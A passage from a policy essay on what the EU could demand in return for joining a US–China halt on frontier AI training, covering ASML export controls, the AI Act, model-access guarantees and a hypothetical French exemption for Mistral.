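Washington may soon take part of that decision away from the Dutch. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, describes the advantage in chipmaking as one the United States shares with its allies, but the bill would overrule allies who disagreed about how to use it. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that allies would have 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to the equipment of any ally that had not. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports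 that the bill would ban all exports to China of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. The Netherlands already restricts some of these, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that his country "will not be dictated to" over a US bill to curb ASML's sales (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China. Sjoerdsma is working with Brussels against the bill and preparing for it to pass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) shows that by July senators were planning to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress should take up this month.

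The Dutch have also tried cooperation. In June, Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, on the same day the European Commission joined. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped to persuade Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough. The bill gained support in Washington over the following months.

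Europe would probably gain more from ASML by using Dutch export controls to support a halt than by threatening to withhold the company's machines. A lasting halt has to prevent anyone from building chip factories that inspectors can't enter, and the Netherlands could do much to prevent this by promising to license machines only for inspected factories. It could ask for something in return. It could also refuse to tighten its present limits on DUV sales until Europe had a say in the halt, which would be more believable than a threat to cut off TSMC. If the MATCH Act passes, Washington will be able to impose the tighter limits itself, and the Dutch will have less to offer.

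### The single market and the AI Act

EU member states can use access to the single market as shared leverage. The market has about 440 million consumers and accounts for 17 percent of world economic output. Negele and colleagues argue that American developers will need foreign customers to recover their rising training costs, and that the EU could ask for assured access to frontier models in exchange for access to its market. The EU has made such trades before, giving Switzerland partial access to the single market only on the condition that it accept the free movement of people.

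A halt would weaken this argument. American companies would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs. Although they would depend entirely on selling their existing models, demand for inference has been growing faster than supply, so a company shut out of Europe could probably sell much of its capacity elsewhere. The hospital in Lyon, however, would lose its model at once. The US government can also restrict sales to Europe. The Biden administration drew up limits on chip sales to 18 of the 27 EU member states, but the Trump administration revoked them.

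The EU could support a halt by barring any model trained above the cap from its market. That would hurt a company that wanted to sell such a model but would have little effect on one that used it privately to build the next model, which is the use that worries Amodei most.

The AI Act already sets conditions for selling the most powerful models. Their developers must document attempts to make a model misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its computers from attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU did not change them when it simplified other digital rules this summer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Amodei's September essay never mentions Europe, although much of what he asks for is already law there. The act does require testing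 and incident reports, but it does not place outside evaluators inside companies or slow training.

In the last week of August 2026 the Commission used its enforcement powers under the act for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent formal questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

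Companies have to answer the Commission's questions, and it can fine those that don't. It can also test models itself or order specific changes. The largest fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of annual turnover. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, that would be €1.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the projected cost of the biggest training run of 2028. A company would take a fine of that size seriously, but might accept it to gain a decisive lead.

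The EU would need a new law to impose a training cap. Under present law, it could offer to accept a halt's tests as proof that a developer has met its European duties. This would be useful to developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that they may have to go through several inconsistent processes if governments' arrangements for access and evaluation diverge. Europe could make them repeat the testing by withholding recognition.

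### Testing, with Canada and the United Kingdom

A halt needs people who can tell whether developers are complying. *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), suggests that Europe act as a broker between rivals, supplying ways to track chips and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. In one of its five scenarios, a serious AI incident leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps pauses, and Europe's experience as a regulator becomes an asset. Beijing might not see a group of American allies as neutral, but it might still prefer European inspectors to American ones.

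CFG wants Europe to do this with partners including Canada and the United Kingdom, and von der Leyen promised in September to work with both on evaluation. The EU needs these partners. Negele and colleagues found that the AI Office and INESIA, the French evaluation institute, had fewer resources and less focused mandates than their British counterpart. So some of Europe's best testers work outside the EU, and the British government could offer their help to the United States without involving the EU.

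Testers also need access to the models. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful one, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The Commission's July plan for AI and cybersecurity consists mostly of recommendations, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, because Brussels depends on access that it has to negotiate. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether such capabilities are available. Europe can't offer much testing until it secures access, and even close allies may object to one another's inspectors.

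### Five terms of joining

Europe could ask for several terms in return for Dutch licences, market access and testers. The table compares five of them by which aim of sovereignty each would serve, what the United States would give up and how the halt would be affected.

| Term | Aim served | Cost to the United States | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote on the limits | Building | Can no longer settle them with China alone | Weaker if Europe can block a tighter cap |
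| Guaranteed access to existing models | Access | Gives up the power it used in June 2026 | Very little |
| One cap for all | Building | No higher limit for its own companies or government | Stronger |
| A review or an end date | Building | Small for a review | A fixed end date weakens it; a review need not |
| A share in a later joint project | Building, control and income | Gives up sole ownership of the next generation of AI | Stronger if members believe the promise |

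A vote on limits to training compute would give Europe a say in whether Mistral can train its next model. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a council of the United States and China sets these limits by consensus. If Europe joined with a veto, it could block lower limits, which might be needed regularly as developers learned to get more from the same compute. EU foreign policy also requires unanimity, so a single objecting government might control Europe's veto. Hungary once used its veto to hold up €18 billion of aid to Ukraine.

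Europe could avoid that problem by asking for a vote only on raising or ending the limits. It could also ask to see everything the inspectors find, a right the draft reserves for the two superpowers. Washington would give up little by agreeing, and a European government that wanted to object would at least know the facts.

Guaranteed access looks like the best bargain. The models already exist, so a hospital in Lyon can keep using one without weakening the halt, and Washington would give up a power it used for only 18 days in June. A written guarantee might not hold in an emergency. It would be stronger if European operators held copies of the models, though this would increase the risk of theft. Mistral would gain nothing, since its customers could buy from the Americans with less fear of being cut off.

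A single cap would help the halt as well as Europe, because China would be unlikely to accept a higher limit for American companies or military laboratories. If American laboratories secretly exceeded the cap, Europe would have to rely on inspectors or its own intelligence services to find out. Nvidia would lose some chip sales if the cap were low. But if existing models are exempt, equal limits on new ones would preserve the American lead, so Europe would gain less from this term than its wording suggests.

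If the halt had an end date, Mistral's investors would know when the company could train large models again. Everyone else would know too, and companies would stock up on chips for that day, which would favour whoever could afford the most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined an initial term of 25 years with a review every five, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

What happens to the halt if members disagree at a review matters more than the date of the review. Mistral would probably want the halt to lapse unless every member agrees to renew it, since any member could then end it. A European government that feared the American head start when development restarts should prefer that the halt continue until every member agrees to stop it. Any member could then prolong the halt, so that government would also risk being bound for a very long time.

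A share in a later joint project would serve the most aims and require the largest concession from Washington. Members would build the next generation of AI together once they knew how to make it safe. A government that expected a share would have less reason to cheat during the halt. However, Washington might not have to keep the promise for decades, and by then Europe could have little left to withhold. The promise would be more credible if the project existed from the start, with a European site and European staff doing the safety research that the halt allowed.

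The things Europe could withhold seem enough to get it guaranteed access, the inspectors' findings and a regular review, but probably not a veto or a large share in whatever comes next.

### Building a frontier model together

Europe might try to avoid needing such terms. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can withhold its best capabilities or dictate terms. If they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily. The paper proposes that middle powers pool their computing capacity, specialised data and researchers, share the first stage of training, and concentrate on promising methods that don't depend on matching American scale. It identifies an opening in reliable AI, because high-value industries want to control and trust a system before they use it widely.

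It cites as precedents Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, but it doesn't have to sell anything. Airbus is closer to what Mensch wants, but it was founded in 1970 and didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

Anton Leicht, who has also criticised the idea that middle powers could force a halt, estimated in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a joint frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest American companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. If the EU paid for all of it, the project would take around 0.6 percent of its annual output. Leicht thinks Europe, Canada, Japan and a few others could afford this together but that no finance ministry would agree to it now. The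 project has no obvious customers, and Washington could press its members to stop.

He is also unenthusiastic about a cheaper project that would stay about four months behind the Americans and publish its models. American companies would have only four months to earn money from each advance before a free model undercut them. Terrorists would also get every dangerous capability four months after it first appeared. And a follower that learns by studying the leaders' models needs continued access to them.

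The project and a halt would undermine each other. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would waste much of the $500 billion, and the worst time for a halt to begin would be three years in, with the money spent and no finished model. But Washington would find it much harder to ignore Europe while such a project was under way, because a halt that left the project running would not last. Middle powers might even start one partly to be paid for stopping it. That is a risky way to bargain, because if no halt came, the race would have one more entrant.

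### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht prefers to trade computing capacity for access. A country would help an American developer build a large data centre quickly, and the developer would promise to release its models there whenever it releases them in the United States. He would make the deal with the company rather than with Washington. The British government tried a technology agreement with the United States, but in December 2025 American negotiators brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed away from its part. A company with a contract and a data centre at stake would have its own reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

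Leicht thinks a country would have to offer about a gigawatt within one or two years for this to appeal to the companies. Carnegie estimates that a much smaller site in Germany would take 42 months, so Germany would need to build about twice as fast. Finland is better placed. A country that made this offer would be giving up electricity that European developers also need.

Equal treatment would not have prevented the June suspension. Leicht said during the suspension that Americans had lost Fable 5 too, so it would not have broken an equal-treatment agreement. He intends such an agreement for cases where Washington considers a model safe enough for every American company but not for Europeans. Extending it to more restricted models such as Mythos 5 would require shared security standards, including rules about customers' ties to China. This became important later in June, when Washington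 restored Mythos 5 to selected Americans before anyone else.

A halt would make access to American models more valuable to Europe. The best model when the halt began might remain the best for years, so a contract covering it would protect a European bank for much longer than it would today. But American companies would have less reason to build data centres in Finland, because they would have chips they no longer needed for training. A government that wanted this bargain would do well to sign it before a halt looked likely.

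### The September strategy

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) makes a broader case for access. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the European experts who wrote it, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited it. The experts finished writing shortly before Amodei's call to slow down. The strategy calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial and considers getting it from foreign suppliers or from a European project. It concentrates on foreign suppliers because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. No company or government funded the work, and industry experts could comment on drafts but not vote on them. Not all contributors endorse every part of it.

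Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports two of the main proposals. Europe should have 15 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5 percent, and an alliance of willing member states should use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML. Tripling Europe's share would require more than tripling its capacity if world capacity also grows. If world capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need about twelve times what it has now.

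A training cap alone would not stop Europe from reaching 15 percent, since Europe could still buy chips for inference. A treaty that also limited world chip production might hold Europe's share near 5 percent. Europe would then have to make the 15 percent another condition of joining. This would be a large concession for the United States and China to make, because every chip that went to Europe would leave one fewer for American and Chinese buyers.

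The experts whom the European Commission brought together in April avoided choosing between the two routes. They gave advice both on building European frontier AI and on strengthening Europe's ability to "access, choose, control and benefit from" anyone's models. Advice on both is easier to agree on than a ranking, but a government negotiating a halt would need to know which route it would give up first.

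An alliance of willing EU governments could act without waiting for all 27, and ASML's export licences need only the Dutch government's approval. Acting this way would be harder if an unwilling member state had something the halt needs to restrict.

### If France kept its developer exempt

Suppose the United States and China propose a cap of 10^25 FLOP, 26 EU governments accept it, and France says it will join only if Mistral may keep training larger models. This case is hypothetical but plausible. Closing a Paris conference in early December, President Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The news list on the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) includes the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign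 AI.

France's power to block the others would depend on the legal form of the cap. In foreign policy, a single government can prevent a common position. If the EU wrote the cap into market law, like the AI Act, a qualified majority could adopt it. To stop it, France, with about 15 percent of the EU's population, would need at least three allies and a combined share above 35 percent. If outvoted, France would argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security, which the treaties leave to the member states. The courts could take years to settle this, and until then Washington would not know whether a European signature covered Mistral.

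Other members would soon ask why they should make sacrifices for France's benefit. The Dutch government would have to restrict ASML's sales to support a halt that France didn't observe. German researchers and investors could move to Paris without a visa, while developers in Berlin stayed under the cap. Mistral could sell its larger models throughout the single market. Some governments might tolerate that because their hospitals and banks would get a strong European model, but others would demand an exemption of their own or a stake in Mistral. Europe would meanwhile have lost much of its bargaining power, since most of what it can offer is Dutch or shared among the members.

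Exempting Mistral could do greater damage to the halt. With the 18,000 chips planned for the start of its service with Nvidia, Mistral could perform more than 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, over fifty times the cap. If it published the resulting model, as it did with ML4, people everywhere could run a system that nobody else was allowed to train. Beijing would ask for the same exemption for a Chinese company, and members of Congress would struggle to explain to OpenAI why it had to stop.

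The superpowers would probably refuse France's terms, and the obvious American response would be to stop selling France chips. But goods move freely within the EU, so a buyer in Belgium could resell chips to France. The United States would have to restrict sales across the EU or persuade the other 26 members to police their trade with France. Biden's chip rules show that the United States is willing to treat member states differently.

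A narrower exemption might survive, under which Mistral could train above the cap only until its models matched the best exempt American ones, and would have to keep the new weights secret and admit inspectors. The world's most capable model would be no more capable than before. But Chinese developers would want the same allowance, and more companies would hold models that someone could steal or misuse. Mistral would also have to stop publishing its best models, and publishing them is much of its appeal to customers who want control.

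France would have a better chance of getting this allowance if it asked on behalf of any developer in the EU. Germany might then hope to use it too, and the Dutch would have a reason to use ASML's licences as leverage for the request.
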